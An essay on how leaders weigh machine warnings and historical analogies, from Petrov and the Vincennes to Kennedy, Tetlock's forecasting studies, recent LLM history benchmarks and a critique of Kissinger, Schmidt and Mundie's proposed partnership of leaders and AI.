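On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow. The satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's account, he did telephone them, but to say the alarm was false.

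Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. The operators who checked the satellite images could not see a missile, and the ground radars, which would detect a missile some minutes later than the satellites, did not confirm the launch. He was still not certain, and once put the odds at about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

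His first reason relied on knowledge of strategy that was not built into the warning system. That reason was sensible but not conclusive, since an attacker might begin by firing a few missiles at the Soviet leadership. The lack of a radar signal was stronger evidence because the radar was a separate system and would not produce the same error.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, though people often credit him with saving the world. His superiors would have looked for confirmation from radar, and the country's leaders would still have had to order retaliation. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with the United States were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

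### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar and other data to track aircraft. Investigators later compared the system's recordings with what the crew had believed.

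| | Aegis recordings | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, matching an Iranian F-14 fighter |

The Vincennes radioed warnings and received no reply. About seven minutes after the aircraft took off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

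Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy found, however, that Aegis had recorded the correct altitude and signal, but people still had to work out from these that the plane was an airliner. An operator also picked up a military signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. The crew therefore believed one misleading reading from their equipment and overlooked several accurate ones.

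The display made this easier because it gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to see whether an aircraft was climbing. A crew member also looked for the flight in a printed timetable and missed it. The captain had reason to fear waiting too long, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark with two missiles the year before and killed 37 sailors. But the captain of the USS Sides, which was nearby, had concluded that the same aircraft was not a threat, and he later criticised the Vincennes for its aggressiveness.

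### Does this mean a human should be in charge?

People were in charge in all four cases, so a rule that a person must decide would have changed none of the outcomes. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons probably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov was right to doubt his computer. But the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe theirs, and American commanders in Vietnam publicised figures that their own staff knew to be false and dismissed better studies that contradicted them.

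Anyone who defends human control must also explain why the person is likely to know when the machine is wrong. Petrov knew that his system was new, knew what sort of attack to expect, and could wait for a second source. The captain of the Vincennes was in a gun battle, and his crew misreported their instrument readings to him. Keating's more recent example is the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese cargo ship.

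These cases are also a poor sample of how people and machines perform. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and similar incidents may still be secret. The Vincennes is famous because 290 people died, and people rarely write about the many days on which a crew read its screens correctly and let an airliner pass.

Nuclear false alarms are also biased evidence about human judgement, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so every officer who dismissed one was right. An officer who dismissed all warnings without looking at them would have had the same perfect record as Petrov, but would have been useless in a real attack. To find out whether people improve on such systems, researchers would need to know how often operators overruled correct warnings as well as false ones, and there have been no correct warnings.

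## What history can teach a decision-maker, and how it misleads

Petrov had no earlier nuclear attack to compare with the warning on his screen, so he reasoned from strategy. Leaders facing more familiar problems usually think of a past case. To use a historical analogy is to draw a conclusion about a present case from a past one because the two seem alike. Much of what people call the wisdom of history consists of such conclusions.

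### Kennedy in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy saw aerial photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a small group of advisers in secret, and at first most of them favoured bombing the sites without warning.

When the Cuban missile crisis began, Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War started. In it, European leaders misjudge one another and lose control of events because of their own military plans. According to History News Network, Kennedy mentioned the book often during the crisis. He took from it that generals tend to ask for strikes, and that once fighting starts, leaders face enormous pressure to continue until they win. He told his brother Robert, the attorney general, that he would not follow a course that let anyone write a comparable book called "The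 Missiles of October" (Library of America, 2012).

During an early meeting in the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy passed the president a note saying he now knew how Japan's leader, Tojo, had felt when planning the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. George Ball, the under secretary of state, also argued that Americans did not expect their own country to launch a surprise attack. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was false because the president had publicly warned Moscow in September not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. That was a real difference, but it did not answer the worry about killing people without notice. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told the president that a naval blockade would be almost as bad as Munich, the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

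Kennedy chose the blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

It is hard to tell how much Tuchman's book contributed to President Kennedy's restraint. The best-known evidence comes from a memoir by his brother Robert, who had reasons to present them both as careful. Tapes of the meetings show that on the first day Robert also wondered about staging an incident as a pretext for war. The London Review of Books instead credits the president's restraint to the lessons of Munich. In its view, those lessons include stating clearly what you will do and keeping up the pressure. LeMay and an admirer of Kennedy therefore drew opposite advice from Munich.

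Tuchman's history may also have been wrong. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a great war in 1914, which would make the war less of an accident. Reading the book could still remind Kennedy that a war might start through miscalculation, but he could not learn from it how likely that was.

The Cuban missile crisis later became a misleading precedent. Because Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, many people concluded that Khrushchev had given in to firmness alone. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitted in 1988 that the secrecy had misled later officials.

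### A procedure for using the past

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a Harvard course for officials on using history, and turned it into *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight*, their methods were meant to slow the "plunge toward action". The main steps are as follows:

1. Separate what you know about the situation from what is unclear and what you merely presume.
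2. When someone offers an analogy, list the likenesses and differences between the two cases. May advised looking for at least three of each.
3. Find out how the issue arose. Draw a timeline and ask who did what, when and why. Neustadt and May called this the Goldberg Rule, after a businessman who asked his managers for "the story" instead of "the problem".
4. For each important presumption, ask what new fact would change your mind.

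In August 1979, for example, American intelligence reported a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Senator Frank Church, who faced a difficult re-election campaign, announced the discovery, and President Jimmy Carter said the status quo was not acceptable. The Senate was then considering SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons.

| Step | What officials could have written down |
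|---|---|
| Known | About 2,600 soldiers with tanks and artillery, but no means of reaching the United States |
| Unclear | When the brigade arrived, and what it was for |
| Presumed | The brigade was new, and Moscow was testing Carter |
| Likenesses to 1962 | Soviet forces in Cuba, discovered by American intelligence, with an election approaching |
| Differences from 1962 | No nuclear missiles, no threat to American territory, and a Soviet government that wanted a treaty |
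| How the issue arose | Soviet ground troops came in 1962, and Kennedy's government knew that some had stayed |

The administration learned that the Soviet brigade had been in Cuba for some 17 years only after demanding a change, and Carter then had to accept its presence. The New York Review of Books says that any of the main participants could have prevented the episode by asking when the unit had arrived. Even without knowing the answer, they could have asked why Moscow would provoke Washington while seeking a treaty. The review also blames the affair for killing SALT II, but that is less certain because the treaty was already in difficulty and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December might have ended it anyway.

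The procedure takes little effort, and the question about the brigade was plainly worth asking. But officials can find three likenesses between almost any two crises, and they cannot judge from a list which differences matter. For that, they need to know what caused the earlier outcome. Neustadt and May also chose cases whose endings they knew, which makes the missing question look more obvious than it was at the time.

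### Three analogies for Vietnam

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson raised the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow, while keeping limits on the bombing of the North. Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines whether historical analogies shape such decisions or only help leaders to defend them. He argues that leaders use analogies to define the situation, assess what is at stake and find a possible response. Analogies also help them judge whether that response would succeed, whether it would be right and what dangers it would bring.

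| Past case | How it made Vietnam look | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950: the United States repelled a communist invasion of the South, but China intervened when American troops neared its border | An attack by the North on a separate country | Send troops, expect to succeed, and avoid provoking China |
| Munich, 1938 | An aggressor's first demand | Resist now or fight a larger war later |
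| Dien Bien Phu, 1954: Vietnamese forces besieged and defeated a French army | A foreign army fighting a determined nationalist movement | Get out, because the United States would probably fail too |

Part of Khong's evidence is that officials used these analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that it was not another Munich.

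The details of the decision are better evidence that analogies shaped it. The Munich analogy could justify resistance of any kind, including much heavier bombing of North Vietnam. The Korean analogy also explains why Johnson held back, since he and his advisers remembered that pushing too far north in Korea had brought China into the war. This close match between the analogy and the policy would be harder to explain if officials had chosen their analogies only to sell the policy.

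But it does not settle how much the analogies mattered. People may write private notes to justify a decision to themselves. Johnson also wanted to protect his domestic programme, which gave him another reason to keep the war limited and quiet. And Vietnam is only one case. History & Policy (2016) argues that policymakers use history to defend decisions they have already made about as often as they sincerely try to learn from it.

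Officials in 1965 had lists of differences between Vietnam and earlier wars. Ball had written a long memorandum in October 1964 explaining why Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel, whereas governments in Saigon kept falling and much of the enemy's strength came from inside South Vietnam. When Ball used the French defeat to argue for withdrawal, Bundy listed differences too, including that France had been a colonial power and that its public had been deeply divided over the war. Both men were doing roughly what Neustadt and May later recommended, and neither persuaded the other. Ball turned out to be right about the war, but a president reading the two memoranda in 1965 had no simple way to tell which differences would be decisive.

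### Why the same few cases come to mind

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders draw on so few cases because people learn most from events that they experienced themselves early in their adult lives or careers and that had large consequences for their country. The fewer other cases they know, the more these events shape their judgement.

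Johnson's advisers fit this pattern. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was the State Department official responsible for East Asia when the Korean War began. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s, so his better analogy also came from personal experience. SlugBooks's description of a book by Jeffrey Record traces the same pattern across generations. Munich led mid-century presidents to use force early, and Vietnam later made presidents wary of using it at all.

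Jervis adds that people notice what happened more than why it happened. Munich failed largely because Hitler wanted more than he had asked for, and perhaps wanted a war. A concession to an opponent with limited aims may work, as the secret promise about Turkey did. A leader who remembers only that a concession led to war knows that concessions can fail, but not when or how often.

### How well experts forecast

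The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades testing whether deep knowledge of a region helps people avoid these mistakes, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave more than 82,000 probability estimates on questions that usually had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

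Tetlock then waited to see what happened and scored the estimates in two ways. Calibration measures whether events that an expert rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A person who always gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance may be well calibrated but has no discrimination.

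As a group, the experts did little better than that person. Statistical models and simple rules that extended recent trends both beat them. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

Politics and length of experience made little difference, but thinking style mattered. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and readily admit exceptions. Foxes did better on both measures. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialities, where they knew enough to build a persuasive story for their theory. They objected that they had answered harder questions or had deliberately erred on the safer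 side. When Tetlock adjusted the scores for these objections, the gap narrowed but did not close.

This suggests that a leader should consult many precedents, but Tetlock found that considering many possibilities can also distort judgement. When he asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios for a country's future, they found each one more believable, and the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. Foxes were especially prone to this. An adviser who can produce twenty vivid precedents in a minute could therefore make a leader's judgement worse, unless somebody also asks how common each outcome has been.

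Tetlock's experts forecast trends over years and had no power over the outcome. A president in a crisis also has to invent options and influence an opponent, and the experts' scores are weak evidence of skill at either.

### What language models know about history

A language model's training data covers far more cases than Rusk or Ball had read about, but older models used this material badly. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that in 2024 Hauser and colleagues tested several of them on a database with 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies. The best model scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

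Newer models do extremely well on school history exams. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training, although their scores varied only slightly from year to year.

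The models' mistakes were often about chronology. When asked in one question which of three documents was written first, several models identified the sources but could not put them in order. Such errors matter for Neustadt and May's third step, which depends on getting the sequence right.

Some essay topics also required the candidate to argue against a given thesis. GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two-thirds of its attempts, but arguing the wrong side hardly affected marks under the marking scheme. Across the models, essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those on the right side.

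Specialist research is much harder for AI models. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations, with about 27 marking criteria each. On the factual and reasoning questions, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 with a standard prompt, and GPT-5.2 scored 14 even in its reasoning mode. Models lost marks for everything they left out, so these scores do not mean that most of the answers were false. A professional-style prompt doubled one model's score, from 13 to 26, and raised the highest score to 36.

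The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting accounts, where most met 2% to 12% of the criteria and the best met 23%. The strongest models were competitive with the historians on historical reasoning, but on terms and facts they were far behind historians who could consult references.

Thousands of writers have covered the Cuban missile crisis, so a prime minister's question about it is closer to the Polish examination. A question about an old border dispute between two small states is closer to the Chinese test, and the conflicting accounts may come from the two governments involved.

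For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested historical events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a distorted one promoted by a government or movement. They asked five small and medium-sized models for policy briefs, news articles, speeches and other texts about these events. With neutral prompts, between 11% and 32% of the answers departed from the factual account, compared with between 81% and 97% when the prompt requested the distorted version. Much of that increase is just models following instructions, and the researchers used other models as judges and compiled the accounts without professional historians. Even so, an official can evidently get a brief that supports a government's version of the past by asking for it.

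### Analogies on request

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, asked models to find a historical parallel for a given event. The models did better on 20 famous analogies, such as Covid-19 and the influenza of 1918, than on 160 events without an accepted parallel. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised the famous pairs. The models sometimes invented events, so some of the methods checked each suggestion against Wikipedia. In one version a model could reject its first candidates and look for better ones, but it did so only about 10% of the time, much like Jervis's leaders, who settle for the first case that comes to mind.

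The way the researchers described an event also affected which analogy the model chose. When they described the 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a protest by people defending democracy, the model compared it to the storming of the Bastille. When they described it as an attempt to overturn a legitimate election, the model compared it to the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used as a pretext to suspend civil liberties. The model compared Edward Snowden's leaks of secret documents to the Pentagon Papers whether the description was friendly or hostile. These are selected examples from an old model, GPT-3.5, so they show that framing can change an analogy but not how often it does so today.

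The study also rates a parallel partly by how closely the two events' results match, and gives results as much weight as the course of events. A president in the middle of a crisis cannot apply that test, because the result is still unknown and is what the analogy is meant to help predict.

More recent models still produce a narrow range of analogies. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for ten distinct and diverse analogies to each of many sentences and stories. On average, the ten answers fell into only about two groups, and the figure for the most varied model, Grok-4.5, was 3.5. Methods that increased variety tended to reduce quality. Some pairs of models also gave very similar answers, so consulting several models may help less than consulting three or four ministers, as Kautilya advised kings to do.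 The study tested everyday and literary analogies, and its numbers may not hold for analogies between wars.

Some AI systems are designed to find a historical parallel for almost anything. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks as Theodore Roosevelt at his presidential library. When a visitor asks about electric cars, the chatbot picks one of 108 stories and uses it to answer, because its designers thought a refusal would be dull. That suits a museum, but a minister's staff need a system that can also report that no past case is close enough to help.

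### Asking for the cause and the documents

Any lesson from history contains a causal claim, for example that firmness made Khrushchev retreat. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four leading models would point out that the evidence did not support such a claim. Each of its six scenarios, all about companies adopting AI, contained a correlation that could not establish a cause. The models gave a proper warning in 92% to 100% of trials when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice on the same evidence.

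He then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the warnings returned in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently supply the relevant information but left it out when asked for a recommendation. Staff can therefore ask a model what caused the earlier outcome before asking it what to do, and ask about causes again after it answers.

Models are less reliable at speaking for people in the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write as, say, an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922, and no model was fully persuasive. An official who asks how Soviet leaders saw the world in 1962 may get a modern caricature. But reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could usually tell that their own answers were weaker when shown better ones alongside. Giving a model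 real documents to compare with its draft may therefore help.

Search tools can find those documents. In *News Deja Vu*, Franklin, Silcock and colleagues built one that matches current news stories with similar articles in old newspapers. It returns real published articles, which a reader can open and check. In 1979, Carter's staff could have learned from a similar search of the public record alone that the brigade might not be new, because Kennedy had discussed the Soviet troops remaining in Cuba at press conferences in 1963.

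## The partnership proposed by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, and the case against it

A tool that finds old newspaper articles leaves the judgement to the reader. Even before he entered government, Henry Kissinger, who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, wanted a similar division of labour between leaders and computers on a much larger scale.

In January 1968 Kissinger wrote a paper on how computers could help top officials. It was for Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who ran for president that year. The historian Niall Ferguson describes it in his foreword to *Genesis*. Kissinger complained that top officials had more information than they could handle in a crisis. He wanted computers to keep them informed about likely trouble spots, including places that nobody yet treated as urgent. The computers would also supply options,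 with the probable consequences of each at home and abroad. After a year as Nixon's adviser, he asked for a computer of this kind. The CIA refused. Ferguson suggests this was probably because Kissinger was already giving the intelligence services enough work.

In the case of the prime minister and the cargo ship, Kissinger's computer would have supplied facts, forecasts and options, but no recommendation. His later writings are less clear about how far the machine's role should extend.

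### From a warning to a proposal

Kissinger returned to the subject in the mid-2010s, when he heard a conference talk about a program that was learning the board game Go. He had nearly skipped the talk, but Smith writes in a review of *Genesis* for the Times of Israel's blogs that Eric Schmidt, then at Google, persuaded him to attend.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger raised three worries about AI. First, it might misunderstand its instructions because it lacks context, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it turned from friendly conversation to racist abuse. Second, it might change how people think. Go players once studied the game partly for what it taught them about life, whereas a Go program only tries to win. Third, it might find good answers that it could not explain.

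Parts of the essay were weak even when it appeared. Kissinger wrote that AI, unlike ordinary automation, sets its own objectives, but the Go program's designers had given it the objective of winning. Other parts have dated. Language models now produce reasons for almost any answer, so a leader today is more likely to get a fluent explanation, which may not be the real one, than no explanation. Because he saw AI as "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy", Kissinger urged developers to think about philosophy and asked for a presidential commission, but he did not propose a partnership.

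Kissinger developed the idea of a partnership between people and AI in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Schmidt and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argued that once AI does a task better than people, failing to use it, at least alongside people, may look "perverse or even negligent". The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* cites another reviewer, Marc Rotenberg, who complained that Kissinger's earlier scepticism had given way to his co-authors' belief that all this was inevitable. The Nation largely agrees, though it still finds some of Kissinger's gloom in the book.

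At an event for the book, Schmidt imagined a computer that correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting an aircraft carrier sink with 5,000 people on board. He said the computer would make that decision but a human almost certainly would not. Human leaders have made similar decisions, however. In May 1940 Churchill ordered the British garrison at Calais to fight on without rescue, hoping to protect the evacuation from Dunkirk. He was accountable for the order, as Schmidt's computer would not be, and he later wrote that he had felt physically sick afterwards.

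The proposal began to include history at about the same time. At another event, which the Computer History Museum describes in *What Is Real?*, Huttenlocher said that people once understood the world through faith, then through faith and reason, and now also through a non-human intelligence. To cope with this intelligence, they would need a new kind of understanding that included philosophy and knowledge of history. Kissinger and Schmidt told *Time* that Kissinger had long feared technologists lacked both.

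Kissinger wrote *Genesis* with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft. He died in November 2023, and the book came out a year later. According to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt says that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter a week before his death. Ferguson attributes the book's optimism to the technologists and its repeated warnings to Kissinger.

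The phrase "merging the will of humans, the knowledge of machines, and the wisdom of history" best summarises the proposal by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie. Smith's review puts it in quotation marks without a page number and uses it to argue that AI companies should hire historians and philosophers, so it is a poor guide to how the merger would work in a cabinet room.

### The argument and its weak point

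The reasoning behind the partnership has four steps:

1. Leaders can grasp only a small part of what bears on a decision. Nor do they learn much on the job, since high office, in a remark of Kissinger's that Smith quotes, "consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it".
2. Machines can grasp far more. In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Foreign Affairs published in 2024, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie hope that AI will look further ahead than people can and find solutions that bring competing interests into line. They describe it as immune to fear and favour.
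3. Reason alone cannot give a people its purposes or win its consent. Communities depend on loyalties and memories that no calculation produces.
4. Machines should therefore inform and advise, while people rule and take responsibility for the use of force.

The claim about leaders' limits is hard to dispute, but more information would not always have helped them. President Johnson sent troops to Vietnam even though he had George Ball's memorandum on how the conflict there differed from the Korean War.

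The claim about machines is weaker. Few studies have tested AI on real statecraft. A language model that gives users the answers they want is not free from favour, and it may also reproduce the fear in the human writing it learns from.

Schmidt defended the step about consent in an NPR interview, which Michigan Public published as *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He said that if you built the perfect computer to tell people what to do, "the people would revolt". Perhaps they would, but citizens already obey unelected central banks and supreme courts. They can tolerate this because elected politicians appoint the members and can change the rules, so a machine with real authority might need similar limits before people accepted it.

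A more serious problem with the conclusion is that the better the machine becomes, the fewer grounds a leader has for overruling it. If it can take far more into account than she can, her disagreement usually means she has missed something, and she might do best to approve whatever it recommends. She would then be deferring to the machine, even though she still signed every order.

A defender of the partnership can reply that the leader decides on ends while the machine reports on means. The prime minister might accept that a boarding has an 80% chance of success and still refuse, because she will not risk killing sailors from a country at peace with hers. This answers only part of the objection, because most real disputes over strategy involve both what will happen and what matters, as Ball and McGeorge Bundy's argument over Vietnam did.

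History might help here by giving a leader questions that did not come from the machine. A prime minister who knows about the Soviet brigade in Cuba will ask how long these shipments have been going on. But a leader has to know which history is relevant, as Kissinger said in 1968, and leaders have often judged that badly.

The chapter on strategy in *Genesis* looks for ways to keep people and machines together as the machines improve. It considers changing people by linking their brains to computers, and teaching machines the unwritten rules by which societies live, which it calls *doxa*. The book's definition of dignity probably excludes AI, which is not born, does not die and feels no fear. By that definition, knowing more would not give a machine the standing of a person, but this does not help a leader who has to decide at short notice whether the machine is right.

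Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie acknowledge in their Foreign Affairs article that the arrangement could fail without anyone noticing. They write that if machines solve problems people should have solved themselves, it may become hard to admit that people have given up too much power, but they propose no test for when that has happened.

### Conquistadors, kings, printing and the bomb

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie base much of their case on analogies. The politics chapter of *Genesis* begins with the Spanish invasion of Mexico in 1519. In the book's account, the Aztecs seem to have taken Hernán Cortés and his men for gods, and the emperor Montezuma received them, accepted their advice and became their hostage before the Spaniards took over. Kissinger had drawn a similar analogy with the Incas in 2018.

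Many historians now doubt that the Aztecs thought the Spaniards were gods. The story comes mainly from accounts written after the conquest, some of them decades later, and it suited the conquerors. Cortés had help from smallpox and from tens of thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who hated Aztec rule. This better-supported history suggests a different warning, that a government that kept AI at a distance could still lose to human rivals who used it.

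The story fits one danger well, that a leader could become a figurehead. After his capture, Montezuma continued to give orders, and for a time his subjects obeyed them, though Cortés was in control. A leader who signs whatever an AI system recommends would be in a similar position. But Cortés wanted gold and power from the start, whereas an AI adviser could reduce a leader to this position without wanting anything.

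In the NPR interview, Schmidt suggested that one might give an AI a constitution and let it rule, like Plato's philosopher-king. He then asked who would write the constitution, and concluded that he preferred democracy. The question is already practical, because the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that it wrote itself and calls a constitution.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie propose separating the philosopher from the king, so that the machine supplies knowledge while a human rules. Kissinger's own career suggests that this separation is hard to maintain. He never held elected office, but as Nixon's adviser he flew secretly to Beijing in 1971 and helped change the course of the Cold War. Smith quotes a passage, drawing on the political philosopher Leo Strauss, about a philosopher who would rule "through proximity to power", and an AI that briefs a leader every morning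 would have that proximity.

The comparison with printing is the oldest of the four. Kissinger made it in an earlier essay, Santa Clara University's *Dr. Henry A. Kissinger Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, where he warned that statesmen who master the facts of a subject may lose their understanding of it. In 2018 he argued that printing let the search for knowledge replace religious doctrine, and that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread. He thought AI had reversed this order, with the technology coming before the philosophy.

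The dates do not support that contrast. Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, more than two centuries before the Enlightenment, so the printing press also came long before its philosophy. In between, printers supplied Europe with religious propaganda and manuals for hunting witches. If the comparison holds, people may need generations to learn how to use AI well, and may do a lot of damage first.

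A more useful difference between the printing press and AI is that a press copies what somebody wrote, and readers can compare one book with another. In *The New Human-Machine World*, Berkowitz (2023) discusses an essay on ChatGPT by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher and concludes that people will depend on systems of knowledge they cannot understand. That is true of some machine answers, but others are easy to check, such as whether a treaty contains a particular clause.

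Kissinger knew the nuclear analogy from experience, and his early work on nuclear weapons shows how badly a clever person can misjudge a new technology in its first years. His *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) argued that the United States should be able to fight a limited nuclear war. Experts such as the strategist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited, and Kissinger later distanced himself from the argument.

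Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist best known for a study of the Cuban missile crisis, are careful when they compare AI with nuclear weapons in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They write that "History is not a cookbook" and list three differences. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI is digital and hard to observe. AI also advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. Neustadt and May recommended listing differences in this way, and these ones rule out simply copying the old treaties.

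Kissinger and Allison are less careful when they dismiss proposals to pause or abolish AI. They write that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. But Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly expanded its own programme. This history contradicts their claim but also justifies some of their caution.

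They recommended that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss AI in person. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security. The agreement covers only the final decision, so either country could still let a machine recommend a launch.

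Nuclear history has less to offer on the partnership because it concerns rivalry between states, and nuclear weapons did not advise leaders. The Soviet computer that scored the balance of power in the early 1980s is a closer precedent, but not an encouraging one. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, also urges leaders to consult nuclear history but admits that "no one knows how likely these risks are".

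### Reviewers and interests

Several reviewers disliked *Genesis*. Publishers Weekly called it "warmed-over" and complained that its predictions swing between disaster and utopia. A *Book review* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes the book as frustrating and the relevance of its historical stories as hard to see. The same reviewer, on the blog Bayesian Investor (2024), thinks that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie either expect too much of brain-computer links or underestimate how fast AI is improving. If machines will soon outperform any enhanced human, people cannot merge with them as equals. But he adds that Kissinger's reputation will lead some political and military leaders to take the risks of AI more seriously.

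Coleman, in *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, is much more favourable, and especially values the book's discussion of the power of technology companies. He also reports that Kissinger imagined international rules like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Schmidt and Mundie doubted that negotiators could keep up with the technology.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie all had interests in the subject. Kissinger chaired a consulting firm and Mundie heads one that advises chief executives, according to their publisher, Hachette Book Group. Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock in 2021, according to The Nation, and has since founded a company that makes military drones. Gizmodo notes that his first report for a government commission on AI called for closer ties between the armed forces and private industry. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to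 build AI for weapons, according to Erskine and Miller.

A partnership between leaders, machines and history would need companies to supply the AI and advisers to explain the history, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie had between them worked in both trades. That is a reason to be careful with claims that readers cannot easily check, such as how soon machines will outperform officials, though it does not make their argument wrong. Kissinger had also sat on the board of Theranos, whose blood-testing machines did not work as it claimed, so his endorsement of a technology was weak evidence by itself. But Schmidt has also taken positions that do little for his industry. After technology executives shared the stage at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, he said that business should not cross a certain line and that political leaders should run the country.

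### The case for deferring more

Alarm about machine advice on war should be weighed against the advice and the leaders that countries already have. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 expecting a quick victory, but the war lasted eight years. Argentina's generals seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, wrongly expecting that Britain would not fight for them. Renic, though a critic of machine advice, lists many passions that have driven states into foolish wars, including revenge, fear, frustration and even love. Software does not feel wounded pride or pressure to agree with the rest of the cabinet.

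Leaders also tend to err towards optimism, and in 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out a simple argument for why this causes wars. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 70 minus 10, or 60, from fighting. B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it expects 50.

| | A expects from war | B expects from war | Total |
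|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts its own forecast | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Both accept that A has a 60% chance | 50 | 30 | 80 |

When each country trusts its own forecast, no peaceful division can satisfy both, because together they expect 110 units from a territory worth 100. If they accepted a common forecast, any division giving A between 50 and 70 units would leave both better off than a war. An impartial machine could therefore prevent some wars, without making any decisions for either government, if both believed its forecasts.

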